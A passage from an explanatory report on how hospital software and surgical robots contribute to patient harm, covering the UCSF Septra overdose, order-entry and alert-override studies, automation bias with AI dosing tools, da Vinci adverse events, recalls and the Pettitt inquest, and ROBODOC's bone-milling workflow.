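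The pharmacist was also the person who had asked for 160. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit. Expecting that number weakened the pharmacist's review more than the crowded room did, because he only had to recognise 160, while a pharmacist who had never discussed the order would have had to ask whether it was right.

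The warnings might still have worked if they had looked different from the rest. According to Seegert, the system could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one. An order a few per cent above the usual limit and an order for 39 times the right dose would both produce an alert that a busy clinician could dismiss.

### The robot and the barcode

In the past, a pharmacy technician would have counted the tablets out of a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway through and asked the pharmacist what was going on. In 2010, UCSF had replaced this step with a $7 million robot that picked tablets from the shelves, sealed them in barcoded packages and fastened the packages together on plastic rings for delivery to the wards. The robot packed Garcia's 38½ tablets the same way it would have packed one.

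The hospital had also stopped having pharmacists check the robot's output because the machine was so accurate, the pharmacist says in a passage by Wachter reproduced on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type. The robot was accurate in that it packed what the order specified, but a technician handling the tablets had also provided a check on the order itself, probably without anyone having planned it. The hospital lost that check when it removed the technician's job.

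The last safeguard was a barcode scan at the bedside. A nurse scans each package, and the computer compares it with the order. This prevents a nurse from giving the wrong drug, or giving it to the wrong patient, but it cannot detect an error in the order itself. When Garcia's nurse scanned the first tablet, the screen indicated that she had 38 more to go.

Every check after the pharmacist's approval therefore tested whether staff were carrying out the order as written. The copying check in Panama did the same. More checks like these would not have helped Garcia. He needed a person or software to compare the order with the one tablet he normally took.

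### What the nurse was thinking

The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to the nurse and that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in that day on a ward she didn't know. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. She knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order, and she expected the barcode check to show whether the dose was right.

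Garcia himself did not object. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, Salber writes, and he swallowed all of them.

The patient later complained of anxiety, mild confusion, tingling and numbness all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care. The hospital fired nobody and has since changed the software and its own procedures.

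*The Nurse*, the chapter about her in Wachter's book, treats her decision as an example of automation bias, which is fair but covers only part of her reasoning. She trusted the screen, but she also trusted two senior colleagues, did not want to look foolish and did not feel entitled to hold up the work. Those pressures existed in hospitals long before computers, but the computer made them worse by giving her a clear confirmation when she was in doubt.

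Carr argues that the robot's official-looking packages "pretty much guaranteed" that the nurse would go ahead. This is too strong, since another nurse might well have phoned to check. Skeptical Scalpel believes that most nurses twenty years earlier would have refused to give 38½ pills, which is plausible but impossible to verify. According to Skeptical Scalpel's summary, the hospital's internal investigation blamed an overcomplicated ordering program, the unfamiliar ward, a busy and distracting pharmacy, alert fatigue and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

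Of these, the ordering program seems the most important, because it is the easiest to change and everything else followed from it. People will always mix up units occasionally, but software can show doctors how many tablets they are ordering before they sign, or refuse a dose dozens of times above the maximum unless a second person independently justifies it.

### Wrong units, weights and decimal points elsewhere

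Garcia's case is unusual for the size of the overdose and how much is publicly known about it, but the type of error is common. *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from CRICO, an insurer of Harvard-affiliated hospitals, describes a woman whose home medication list gave her dose of the heart drug digoxin as 0.0625, with no unit. By the time she moved to a rehabilitation facility, the dose had become 0.625 milligrams, ten times too high. The facility's computer did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor correctly converted the figure to 625 micrograms, but the dose should have been about 62 micrograms.

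The pharmacist there received a warning that the order exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the doctor, but he or she overrode the warning without doing so. A nurse gave the drug as ordered, and the patient died. At UCSF, too, a clinician dismissed a correct warning from the software.

In other cases the software cannot detect the error because the information it relies on is wrong. The child in *Weighty Mistake* weighed 25 pounds, but a nurse in the emergency department entered 25 kilograms, so any dose calculated from the weight would be 2.2 times too large. No one noticed during the visit. The child received four of the larger doses but, luckily, suffered nothing worse than mild diarrhoea. In a second case study from AHRQ, one hospital's system proposed the epilepsy drug phenytoin three times a day by default. The hospital changed the default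 to once a day only after an error.

Dosing errors still kill people. Gupta (2026), a physician at Johns Hopkins, cites the 2024 death of De'Markus Page, a two-year-old who received an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point.

### How often the software contributes

Individual cases cannot show how often order entry systems cause errors. The best-known attempt to find out is Koppel and colleagues' *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), which examined one widely used system at a large teaching hospital from 2002 to 2004. They surveyed 261 junior doctors (88% of those who used the system), held five focus groups and 32 long interviews, and followed doctors and nurses at work.

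Koppel and colleagues identified 22 ways in which the drug-ordering system made errors more likely. Doctors could not see all of a patient's drugs on one screen, because the information was spread across several. They mistook a display of the tablet sizes in the pharmacy's stock for advice about the usual dose. They could also order a drug without seeing that the patient was already on it through another function of the system, which led to double doses. Three quarters of the junior doctors reported observing each of these risks, and the researchers concluded that the risks arose at least weekly.

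Defenders of order entry replied that the system was old and that the study covered only one hospital. Another hospital with newer software might indeed see some of these problems rarely or never. But the types of error are harder to dismiss, because UCSF's system, which Wachter considered arguably the best available, still carried a unit over from one order to the next. A more serious limitation is that Koppel and colleagues counted risks, not injuries, and did not compare them with the errors the same doctors would have made on paper.

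A later study used records of errors that had actually happened. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), a project at six sites that the FDA sponsored, examined 2,522 reports of medication errors made at the ordering stage. Two pharmacists independently reviewed each report. They judged that 1,308 of the errors (52%) had something to do with order entry, and divided these into two groups:

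| The software's part in the error | Reports | Share of the 1,308 | Share of all 2,522 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It actively contributed | 171 | 13% | 7% |
| It did not cause the error, but a better system might have prevented it | 1,137 | 87% | 45% |

The software contributed to relatively few of the reported errors but failed to prevent many more. Wrong doses were among the most frequent problems, along with duplicate orders and orders that never reached the right place. These errors often delayed patients' medicine.

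As with adverse event reports, these percentages do not measure how often errors occur. Many reports were also too vague to show what went wrong, and the reviewers could assign a cause in only 403 cases. The distinction between contributing to an error and failing to prevent it is also blurry in practice, as in Garcia's case, where the software did both.

### Did order entry raise or lower mortality?

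In 2005 Yong Han and colleagues reported that mortality among children transferred to Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh from other hospitals rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced computerized order entry. They studied 1,942 of these children over the 13 months before the change and the five months after. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of death were still about three times higher with the new system.

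The main suspicion was delayed treatment rather than overdoses. Staff could previously order drugs while a sick child was still on the way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and someone had registered the admission. Doctors and nurses also spent more time at computers and less at the bedside, and the hospital had moved its intensive care drugs to a central pharmacy. Each of these changes could delay treatment for a critically ill child.

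Other children's hospitals did not see the same effect. In Seattle, Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues studied an intensive care unit for 13 months before and 13 months after order entry was introduced. Mortality fell from 4.2% to 3.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At Stanford's children's hospital, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that hospital-wide mortality fell by about 20% after the hospital introduced order entry.

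All three studies compare one period with another at a single hospital, so anything else that changed at the time could account for part of the result. The Stanford figure is particularly uncertain, plausibly ranging from almost no reduction to 40%. Together, the studies make it unlikely that order entry generally increases mortality. They do not refute the Pittsburgh finding, which covered only the first five months of a rapid introduction, when staff were still learning and the hospital had just rearranged its work. Wachter similarly suggested that patients avoid a hospital that has just installed a new computer system, but he also said he would not go to one without up-to-date technology.

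The evidence on errors, as opposed to deaths, favours the computers. Koppel and colleagues acknowledged earlier studies that reported error reductions of up to 81%. Reviews find moderately strong evidence that order entry with drug-related decision support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it reduces injuries from drugs. A reduction in injuries is harder to demonstrate because most errors harm nobody. Wachter said in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and the research is consistent with at least a milder version of that claim.

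### How often clinicians override warnings

Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings they see. The AHRQ commentary on the phenytoin case reports override rates of up to 95%. One of the larger studies covered three years at a teaching hospital with nearly 800 beds. According to Healthcare Dive, clinicians there overrode nearly three quarters of medication alerts, and the researchers judged 40% of the overrides inappropriate. If that proportion holds for all overrides, clinicians wrongly dismissed about three in ten alerts.

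The total was close to 340,000 overrides, or about 310 a day. According to a summary by AHRQ, clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss warnings about duplicate drugs and allergies, but mostly wrong to dismiss those about a patient's age or poor kidney function, both of which affect how much of a drug is safe. The hospital had built the system itself some years earlier, so the results may differ for commercial systems.

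A high override rate therefore does not prove carelessness. In an intensive care study that AHRQ also summarises, most overrides were appropriate and caused no harm. The researchers found seven drug injuries, which were more likely when the override was inappropriate. According to AHRQ, another group found that antibiotic prescriptions for which clinicians had dismissed an alert were associated with dosing errors, many of which reached patients and caused symptoms. The group used its findings to remove some of the useless alerts.

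A clinician with alert fatigue who dismisses nearly every alert will usually be right, as the Therac-25 operators usually were when they cleared a malfunction message. The habit is reasonable until a serious warning looks like the others. Training clinicians to take alerts more seriously would do little while most alerts deserve to be dismissed.

Designers can also make a warning difficult to override, but this has its own risks. AHRQ's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes a randomised trial by Brian Strom and colleagues involving the same antibiotic Garcia took. The antibiotic can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Half of the clinicians got a warning that nearly blocked them from prescribing the two drugs together. They abandoned the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with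 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

The trial does not rule out every use of order blocking. Doctors occasionally have good reason to combine those two drugs, but it is hard to think of a good reason to give a boy 38½ tablets of Septra at once. Blocking makes most sense for doses so extreme that almost no patient could need them, and such orders are rare enough that a block would seldom delay treatment.

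### Experiments on automation bias in prescribing

Clinicians tend to override warnings when software gives too many of them. They can also trust software too much, for example by assuming a prescription is safe because no warning appeared. Researchers measure this automation bias in simulations, where they know which prescriptions are wrong.

In 2017, David Lyell and colleagues in Australia tested how decision support affected prescribing by 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system, which gave correct support in some cases, incorrect support in others, and none in the rest. Correct support reduced the number of prescribing errors that students missed by 38% to 47%, depending on task difficulty and interruptions. When the support failed to flag an error, students missed 25% to 33% more errors than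 with no support. They acted on false warnings more than half the time.

The students evidently relied on the software instead of doing some of their own checking. Neither harder tasks nor interruptions made the effect noticeably worse, which suggests that a quieter pharmacy alone would not have fixed the problem at UCSF. However, students may trust software more than experienced doctors do, and they knew that no real patient would be harmed.

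In an earlier experiment in 2014, Kate Goddard and colleagues had 26 British general practitioners prescribe for 20 invented patients, first on their own and then after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. After seeing the advice, the doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 5%. The advice therefore improved their prescribing overall, but it also introduced errors that they had avoided on their own.

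The two experiments help explain how order entry can reduce errors on average and still contribute to a case like Garcia's. They also suggest that the benefit depends on how often the software is right. If it is nearly always right, clinicians will have few chances to learn where it fails.

### AI that suggests or checks doses

The software at UCSF compared doses with fixed limits. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also read a patient's notes and take into account the diagnosis, test results and other drugs. This could in principle produce fewer pointless alerts and catch errors that a fixed limit would miss. In 2025 Jasmine Ong and colleagues in Singapore tested a model on prescribing errors planted in invented cases from 16 medical specialties. Pharmacists did best when they worked with the model. For errors that could have caused serious harm, they were about one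 and a half times as accurate with the model as alone.

This is encouraging, but a short test with invented cases cannot show whether pharmacists would still check as carefully after months of mostly correct output. Wachter raised this problem in Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026). His host, the Stanford physician Euan Ashley, had tried an AI scribe, which drafts consultation notes from the conversation. The draft was so well written that Ashley's attention slipped, and he read a few words past a drug the patient was not taking before noticing the error. Wachter asked what would happen the fiftieth time, after 49 good drafts.

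A scribe does not set doses, but an error in its notes could lead to a medication error. If the record lists a drug that the patient does not take, another doctor may renew it. Later checks would then compare each package with a mistaken order, as the barcode scan did at UCSF.

Wachter admitted that he had very few ideas for keeping people vigilant. One was for clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the software's. Doctors did this in Goddard's experiment, but some still abandoned correct answers. Another was for hospitals to insert deliberate errors to see whether staff catch them, as airport security does with images of weapons, provided that none reached a patient. In the long run, he expects a second AI to check the first. That would help only if the second system assessed the prescription independently, using the patient's records. If it only confirmed that the paperwork was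 consistent, it would have the same weakness as the barcode scan.

The University of Utah advice column *Dear Abby PharmD should I second guess AIs every move* (2026) gives pharmacists similar advice. It recommends "calibrated trust", meaning that pharmacists should rely on the software where it is strong and on themselves where they know more. A pharmacist may know, for example, that a patient stopped taking an interacting drug three weeks ago. This advice is sensible, but it would not have prevented Garcia's overdose. The staff already knew everything they needed to spot it, and the software had warned two of them.

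A clinician who misses an error made by AI may still be legally liable for it. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor for trusting a system that was right the last 20 times. Besides being unfair, holding the doctor liable could make patients less safe, because a vendor has less reason to prevent its software's mistakes if it expects the doctor to be held liable for them.

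## The da Vinci robot and injuries in surgery controlled by the surgeon

The surgeon makes every decision and movement with the da Vinci, which leaves little room for the automation bias that affects users of dosing software. Faults in the machinery, poor training and poor teamwork still injure patients, and all of these would remain if engineers made the robot more autonomous. Surgeons performed more than 10,000 procedures a day with Intuitive's robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026).

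### How the robot follows the surgeon's hands

The surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table, views a magnified three-dimensional picture through a viewer, and moves a pair of hand controls. A cart next to the patient carries four arms, one for the camera and three for instruments. A second cart holds the video equipment. Staff at the bedside insert the instruments and swap them as the surgeon needs.

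The software alters the surgeon's movements in two ways before they reach the instrument. Motion scaling shrinks them, so that at a setting of 3 to 1, the instrument tip moves one centimetre when the hand moves three. Tremor filtering removes the fast, tiny shaking that every hand has and lets the slower, deliberate movements through. Neither function checks whether a movement is safe, so if the surgeon steers the instrument into an artery, it will go in.

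Each instrument enters the body through a narrow tube in a small incision. It has to pivot exactly at the incision, a fixed point called the remote centre of motion, or the shaft would drag on the wound. On the da Vinci, once staff have lined the arm up with the incision, the arm's mechanical structure holds the pivot in place and the instrument's tip can reach anywhere in a cone-shaped space below the pivot.

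### When the robot stops and when it keeps going

The instruments stop moving if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, and the emergency stop button locks the arms. The robot also stops with a system error when it detects certain faults in itself. Staff can clear some errors by resetting the system. Others end the robotic part of the operation, and the team has to finish with hand-held instruments or switch to open surgery.

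These protections cover only the faults that the robot detects. In December 2025 Intuitive warned hospitals about 47 da Vinci 5 consoles with outdated display software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) explains that one or both of the viewer's displays could fail without triggering an error. If both failed, the surgeon would see nothing while the instruments stayed active. The surgeon would probably look up, which stops the instruments, but it would be safer for the robot to stop them itself. Intuitive's instructions also require someone at the bedside to move the instruments to a safe position while watching a separate monitor, so the surgeon must quickly tell the bedside staff what has happened.

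### Fourteen years of adverse event reports

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, is still the broadest study of failures in this kind of surgery. One co-author, Nancy Leveson, had investigated the Therac-25 accidents. The team searched more than 2.9 million reports from 2000 to 2013 in the FDA's MAUDE database for those involving robots for minimally invasive surgery. The results are mostly about the da Vinci because it was the only robot cleared for this range of operations when the team wrote the paper.

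The reports are mostly free text. The researchers wrote software to extract the type of operation, the malfunction, any injury and the surgical team's response from each one, and they reviewed its output by hand. They took the number of operations from Intuitive's annual reports and investor presentations.

They found 10,624 events in about 1.75 million US operations, or roughly one for every 160. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 160 cases, the person filing the report mentioned an injury in the description but labelled the event a malfunction or "other". The table gives the main types of failure, which overlap because one report can describe several.

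| Failure | Reports | Share of all reports | Reported as injuries | Reported as deaths | Team switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical sparks, or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Instruments moved without a command, did not respond or were not recognised | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 | 93 |
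| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 | 145 |

System errors rarely came with a reported injury, but they led the team to abandon the robot in more than 60% of cases. In those cases the robot's self-monitoring worked as intended, and the patient's safety then depended on whether the team could continue without the robot. Sparks, by contrast, seldom interrupted the operation but accounted for the most injuries in the table, mainly burns. Surgeons use electric current to cut and seal tissue, and a hole in an instrument's insulating cover can let the current reach the wrong place.

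Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that their rates are minimums. Studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in about 3% of operations on average, six times the rate in MAUDE. Reports per year rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013 while operations increased tenfold, but some of that rise may reflect a 2012 change in how Intuitive reported broken cables and publicity about safety concerns in 2013. The combined rate of injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007. If that figure is right, newer models and growing experience did not make robotic surgery noticeably safer, though surgeons may also have taken on harder operations.

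### Heart, head and neck surgery

From 2007 to 2013, there were 52 reported deaths per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Teams in the first group of specialties also gave up using the robot about three times as often. The difference in injury rates, 91 against 72 per 100,000, could be due to chance.

*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, repeats the study's finding that adverse events overall were 2.2 times as common in the first group. That figure counts switches to non-robotic surgery as adverse events, along with injuries and deaths. Switching is often the right decision, so the ratio is a poor measure of harm.

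Heart operations kill more patients however surgeons perform them, and the study has no comparison with open surgery, so the ninefold difference in deaths does not measure how much more dangerous the robot is in the chest. The researchers also had to estimate the number of operations in the smaller specialties by subtraction. They suggest that harder procedures, less frequent use of the robot and less experienced teams explain the gap. This is plausible, but their data could not test it.

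### Faulty instruments or human mistakes?

Device failures appear in only five of the 144 death reports. The researchers manually reviewed the 86 death reports from before 2013. The people who filed them attributed half of those deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's health and six to mistakes by staff, and gave little or no explanation for the rest.

Malfunctions look much more important among injuries. They were involved in 254 of the 410 injury reports that the researchers read (62%), while mistakes by the surgeon or staff accounted for 29 (7%). But manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of all the reports in the study, and they are far more likely to report a broken instrument than a surgeon's error, which they may never hear about. The share of injury reports linked to a malfunction also drops to 32% (443 of 1,391) over the whole period, including 2013.

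Many injuries have more than one cause. In one report from a heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The team lacked adequate training for this. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. Practising for such a failure might have prevented the injury.

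Later analyses are narrower. The 2026 review cites a study of gynaecological reports from 2010 to 2020, which found that instruments and accessories failed more often than the robot itself. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) found 31 complications since 2014 that reports attributed to robotic staplers and that needed at least drug treatment. Failure to form a proper line of staples was among the most common problems.

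### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

A recall does not always mean that hospitals send the product back. It can also mean that the manufacturer inspects or repairs it on site. Besides the display problem, Intuitive began three recalls between November 2025 and April 2026 that concern hidden faults:

- **Arms that had failed a test.** After a drive screw broke in some arms, Intuitive introduced a test in 2022 to find screws that were bent and might fail. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) says that, because of a software error, the test did not tell technicians whether an arm had passed. Failed arms therefore stayed in use. The recall covers 219 units.
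- **Screws that may break.** The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) covers 2,781 units. Six screws hold the mount for the tube through which the instrument enters the body. If all six broke during surgery, the mount could come off and the instrument tip could move in ways the surgeon did not intend. Fewer breaks would not affect the operation, so staff can find the problem beforehand by checking the joint for looseness.
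- **Incomplete staple lines.** Intuitive Surgical (2026) had received five reports by February 23 of bleeding after its stapler failed to close a blood vessel completely. One of the patients died. The FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall* puts this recall in the most serious class.

The stapler problem is the most worrying of the three because it has already been linked to a death and the surgeon had little warning. MedTech Dive reported that the da Vinci had indicated a completed firing before staff found the incomplete staple lines. The surgeon decided to staple and watched it happen, but the message described the stapler's mechanism, while the patient's safety depended on the state of the vessel. Intuitive was still investigating the cause in March 2026.

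### The death of Stephen Pettitt

In February 2015 Stephen Pettitt, aged 69, became the first person in the UK to have robotic surgery on the mitral valve, which stops blood from flowing backwards in the heart, at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. The surgeon had to switch to open heart surgery to finish the operation, and Pettitt died days later of multiple organ failure. An expert told the inquest that conventional surgery would have carried a 1–2% risk of death, according to the Oxford Times' *Family wants lessons to be learned after death of robotic heart surgery*.

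It was also the surgeon's first robotic mitral valve repair. He had practised with the equipment unsupervised and had watched only four such operations, according to *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, a summary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. He had received no face-to-face training on the robot. The inquest heard that he had declined training and later told a colleague he could have done more practice runs, according to the BBC's *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'*.

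The hospital relied on proctors, experienced users of the robot who attend a surgeon's early operations. The clinical director, who approved the operation "slightly hesitantly", did so partly because proctors would be there. But they left partway through, and a hospital robotics coordinator testified that no one on the staff had known they were going. It emerged on the last day of the inquest that, even if they had stayed, they could have advised the surgeon but not taken over, because they came from abroad and were not registered to practise in the UK.

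The operation went wrong gradually. Some stitches were out of line, the surgeon could not position the ring that supports the valve, and blood covered the camera. During a valve repair the surgeon clamps off the heart's blood supply, which the heart tolerates for a limited time. A cardiac surgeon told the inquest that concern grows after two or three hours, and Pettitt's heart was clamped off for more than six.

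The team had not agreed in advance when to switch to open surgery, so the surgeon had to decide in the middle of a difficult repair, when each further attempt may have seemed likely to succeed. A time limit, such as two hours, with another person watching the clock, would have given the team a reason to stop while the heart was in better condition. Nobody can know whether that would have saved the patient, but it would have required no new technology and little extra training.

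The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that Pettitt died of complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance". The robot contributed by making the operation slower and harder for a surgeon who had not learned to use it. The press and legal accounts of the inquest mention no malfunction, and blood can cover the camera in any keyhole operation. The hospital trust dismissed the surgeon, stopped its robotic heart programme and apologised to Pettitt's widow. A police investigation led to no charges.

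Lack of skill is the best-supported explanation, but poor communication made it more dangerous. The coordinator described a tense atmosphere in the operating theatre, and the staff did not know that their expert advisers were leaving. Such problems are especially likely to affect a surgeon at a console, who cannot see who is in the room or what the bedside staff are doing while looking into the viewer. There is little evidence on how often poor communication injures patients. Alemzadeh and colleagues list mistakes in changing instruments and in dealing with technical faults among the practices that contributed to serious events, but they did not count these mistakes.

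### Training rules after the inquest

Dilks found that no guidelines covered training for the procedure, the use of proctors or what to tell patients, according to Counsel's *Robotics the future of surgery*. In January 2019 she sent the Royal College of Surgeons of England a formal report on preventing further deaths. Hospitals did have local rules, and the Department of Health had recommended in 2003 that a hospital committee approve every new procedure. But Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Effective national guidance for the introduction of innovative surgeries is lacking* that little was known about what these local rules contained or whether anyone followed them.

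RCS England published general guidance on surgical innovation in 2019 and guidance on robotic surgery in December 2025. Its *New guidance demands robust training and governance as robotic surgery rolls out* says that surgeons should complete proctored operations and pass a competency assessment before they operate independently. It also says that every hospital trust should have a group that approves these surgeons and reviews their results. Newcastle already had proctors, so the assessment and the approval group are the more important additions.

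Heart surgery will soon test these rules. For decades, Intuitive gave heart surgery little emphasis because of limitations in its earlier robots (Kelly, 2026, *Intuitive expands push into cardiac market with CE mark*). In September 2026, the company obtained European approval for cardiac use. More hospitals may now start robotic heart programmes with surgeons who are new to the technique.

### Force feedback on the da Vinci 5

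Surgeons using older da Vinci models could barely feel what the instruments touched. They judged force by eye, from how much tissue stretched or a thread tightened. Force feedback instruments for the da Vinci 5 measure the force on the tissue, and the hand controls push back accordingly. In September 2026, Intuitive announced European approval for these instruments.

Force feedback could help prevent injuries caused by pulling or pressing too hard, especially while a surgeon is still learning to judge force by eye. It would not prevent a stray spark or an incomplete staple line, and it would not have addressed the lack of a plan for switching to open surgery in Newcastle. Surgeons who rely on it will also need to notice if the sensor is wrong.

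### Humanoid robots controlled by surgeons

The da Vinci is a large, expensive machine built only for surgery. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja et al., 2026) tested whether a general-purpose humanoid robot could do similar work. Such a robot might cost less, take up less space and do other jobs in the hospital. The researchers, from the University of California, San Diego, used the Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid. A surgeon controlled its arms from a console with two hand controls, a foot pedal and a video headset, so the robot had no autonomy in surgery.

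The team attached instruments designed for human hands to the humanoid robot's wrists. The biggest difference from the da Vinci was that the humanoid has no mechanical structure to hold the instrument's pivot point at the incision. Instead, its head camera located the incision from printed markers, and software calculated how to move the wrist around that point. As with the Therac-25, software replaced a protection that an older design had built into the hardware. A small error in locating the incision can become a larger one at the instrument tip.

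In bench tests, the instrument strayed from a straight line by about 1.3 millimetres, close to the accuracy of clinical robots. The error was about 10 millimetres on a circle 80 millimetres across. The robot responded to the surgeon's hand after 156 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 150 milliseconds researchers consider desirable.

Thirteen surgeons then moved small objects between pegs, a standard training exercise. They took 118 seconds on average with a da Vinci Xi, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with jointed hand-held instruments. They had practised with the hand-held instruments for only about five minutes and might have done much better with ones they knew, so the humanoid's advantage over manual surgery is less impressive than the times suggest.

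The main test was removing the gallbladder from two live pigs. One senior surgeon operated from the console in both cases, with another surgeon assisting at the bedside. Neither operation required a switch to conventional surgery. The first had no major complications, and the second had a small bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled.

| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
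| Active time at the console | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than 1 minute | 7 | 4 |

The console times exclude the interruptions, so they cannot be compared with the full length of an ordinary operation. The amount of lost time is unclear because Liang and colleagues say repositioning typically took at least three minutes, yet they count fewer long pauses than repositionings. The pivot drifted as the pig breathed and the robot's base shifted, and the team stopped to recalibrate when the drift became large. The robot also overheated at times. The second operation was faster, but with two pigs and one surgeon, this could reflect practice, an easier gallbladder or both.

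People still did much of the work by hand. Surgeons made the incisions and inserted the tubes, and assistants changed instruments and cleaned the camera. A human assistant also held the camera and pulled tissue aside most of the time, though a second humanoid did this briefly in the first operation. The surgeons clipped the gallbladder's duct and artery by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. This is one of the most critical steps because clipping the wrong duct can cause a severe injury.

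Four members of the surgical team rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. They reported that its limited strength and reach required frequent repositioning and extra vigilance from the surgeon. The team had covered the robot's arms with gloves to keep them clean, which would not be sterile enough for operations on people.

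## Bone-milling and waterjet robots that carry out a plan the surgeon approved

In the 1992 hip replacement in Sacramento, the ROBODOC robot hollowed out the patient's thigh bone by itself while the surgeon watched. Robots of this kind, which specialists grade anywhere from level 2 to level 4, have cut human tissue under supervision ever since. With ROBODOC, the surgeon made the important choices before the cutting began and after that could pause, stop or recalibrate the robot but not steer it, according to ECRI's *Product Review* (2014). The manufacturer, Integrated Surgical Systems, described the robot as "under direct control by the surgeon" in its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008), which is accurate only if being able to stop a machine counts as controlling it.

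### From the scan to the finished cavity

In a hip replacement, the surgeon fits a metal stem into the hollow centre of the thigh bone, or femur. Surgeons usually shape the cavity for the stem by hammering in rasps. ROBODOC's developers expected a more exact cavity to help the bone grow onto the stem, so that the implant would last longer without cement. They also hoped to avoid the cracks that hammering can cause.

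Caetano da Rosa (2007), in *Robodoc*, a history of the machine in Germany, describes it as a converted industrial robot that weighed 300 kilograms and cost more than a million Deutschmarks. An operation went roughly as follows:

1. **Scan.** The surgeon put metal locator pins into the femur, and the patient had a CT scan that showed both the bone and the pins.
2. **Plan.** On a computer, the surgeon chose a stem and positioned it inside a three-dimensional model of the bone. The software worked out the shape of the cavity.
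3. **Fixing the bone.** The surgeon opened the hip by hand and removed the head of the femur. A rigid holder kept the leg still.
4. **Matching the plan to the bone.** The robot located the pins and used them to line up the plan with the patient's femur.
5. **Milling.** A cutter turning 70,000 times a minute removed the bone in about 20 minutes, while a jet of water cooled it. The surgeon followed the work on a monitor.
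6. **Implanting.** The surgeon took out the pins and inserted the stem by hand. The socket on the other side of the joint was also manual work.

The surgeon could interrupt the milling at any time, and a force sensor provided a further check. But the robot could not change the plan during the operation or adjust its path in response to resistance.

Everything after step 4 depends on that step, which engineers call registration. The software searches for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that bring the points measured on the patient, *pᵢ*, as close as possible to the same points on the scan, *qᵢ*. It does this by minimising the sum of the squared distances between them:

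Σ |*R pᵢ* + *t* − *qᵢ*|²

Because bone is rigid, the software can use the positions of three pins to calculate where every other part of the femur is, including parts that nobody can see. Three points in bowel would give almost no information about the tissue between them. The FDA therefore cleared ROBODOC only for operations in which the surgeon can use rigid anatomical structures as references.

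Rigidity also means that a small error affects the whole cut. If the rotation is wrong by 1°, the far end of a cavity 150 millimetres long will be about 2.6 millimetres out of place. If the bone shifts in its holder after registration, the whole cut will also be out of place.

TSolution One, ROBODOC's successor, follows the same steps with some improvements. The surgeon no longer needs to implant pins before the scan. Instead, the surgeon touches points on the bone with a probe, and the software fits those points to the surface of the model. The company's FDA summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), describes two small markers in the bone that let the team restore the registration if the bone moves. The hand-held control has a stop button that mechanically latches when pressed.

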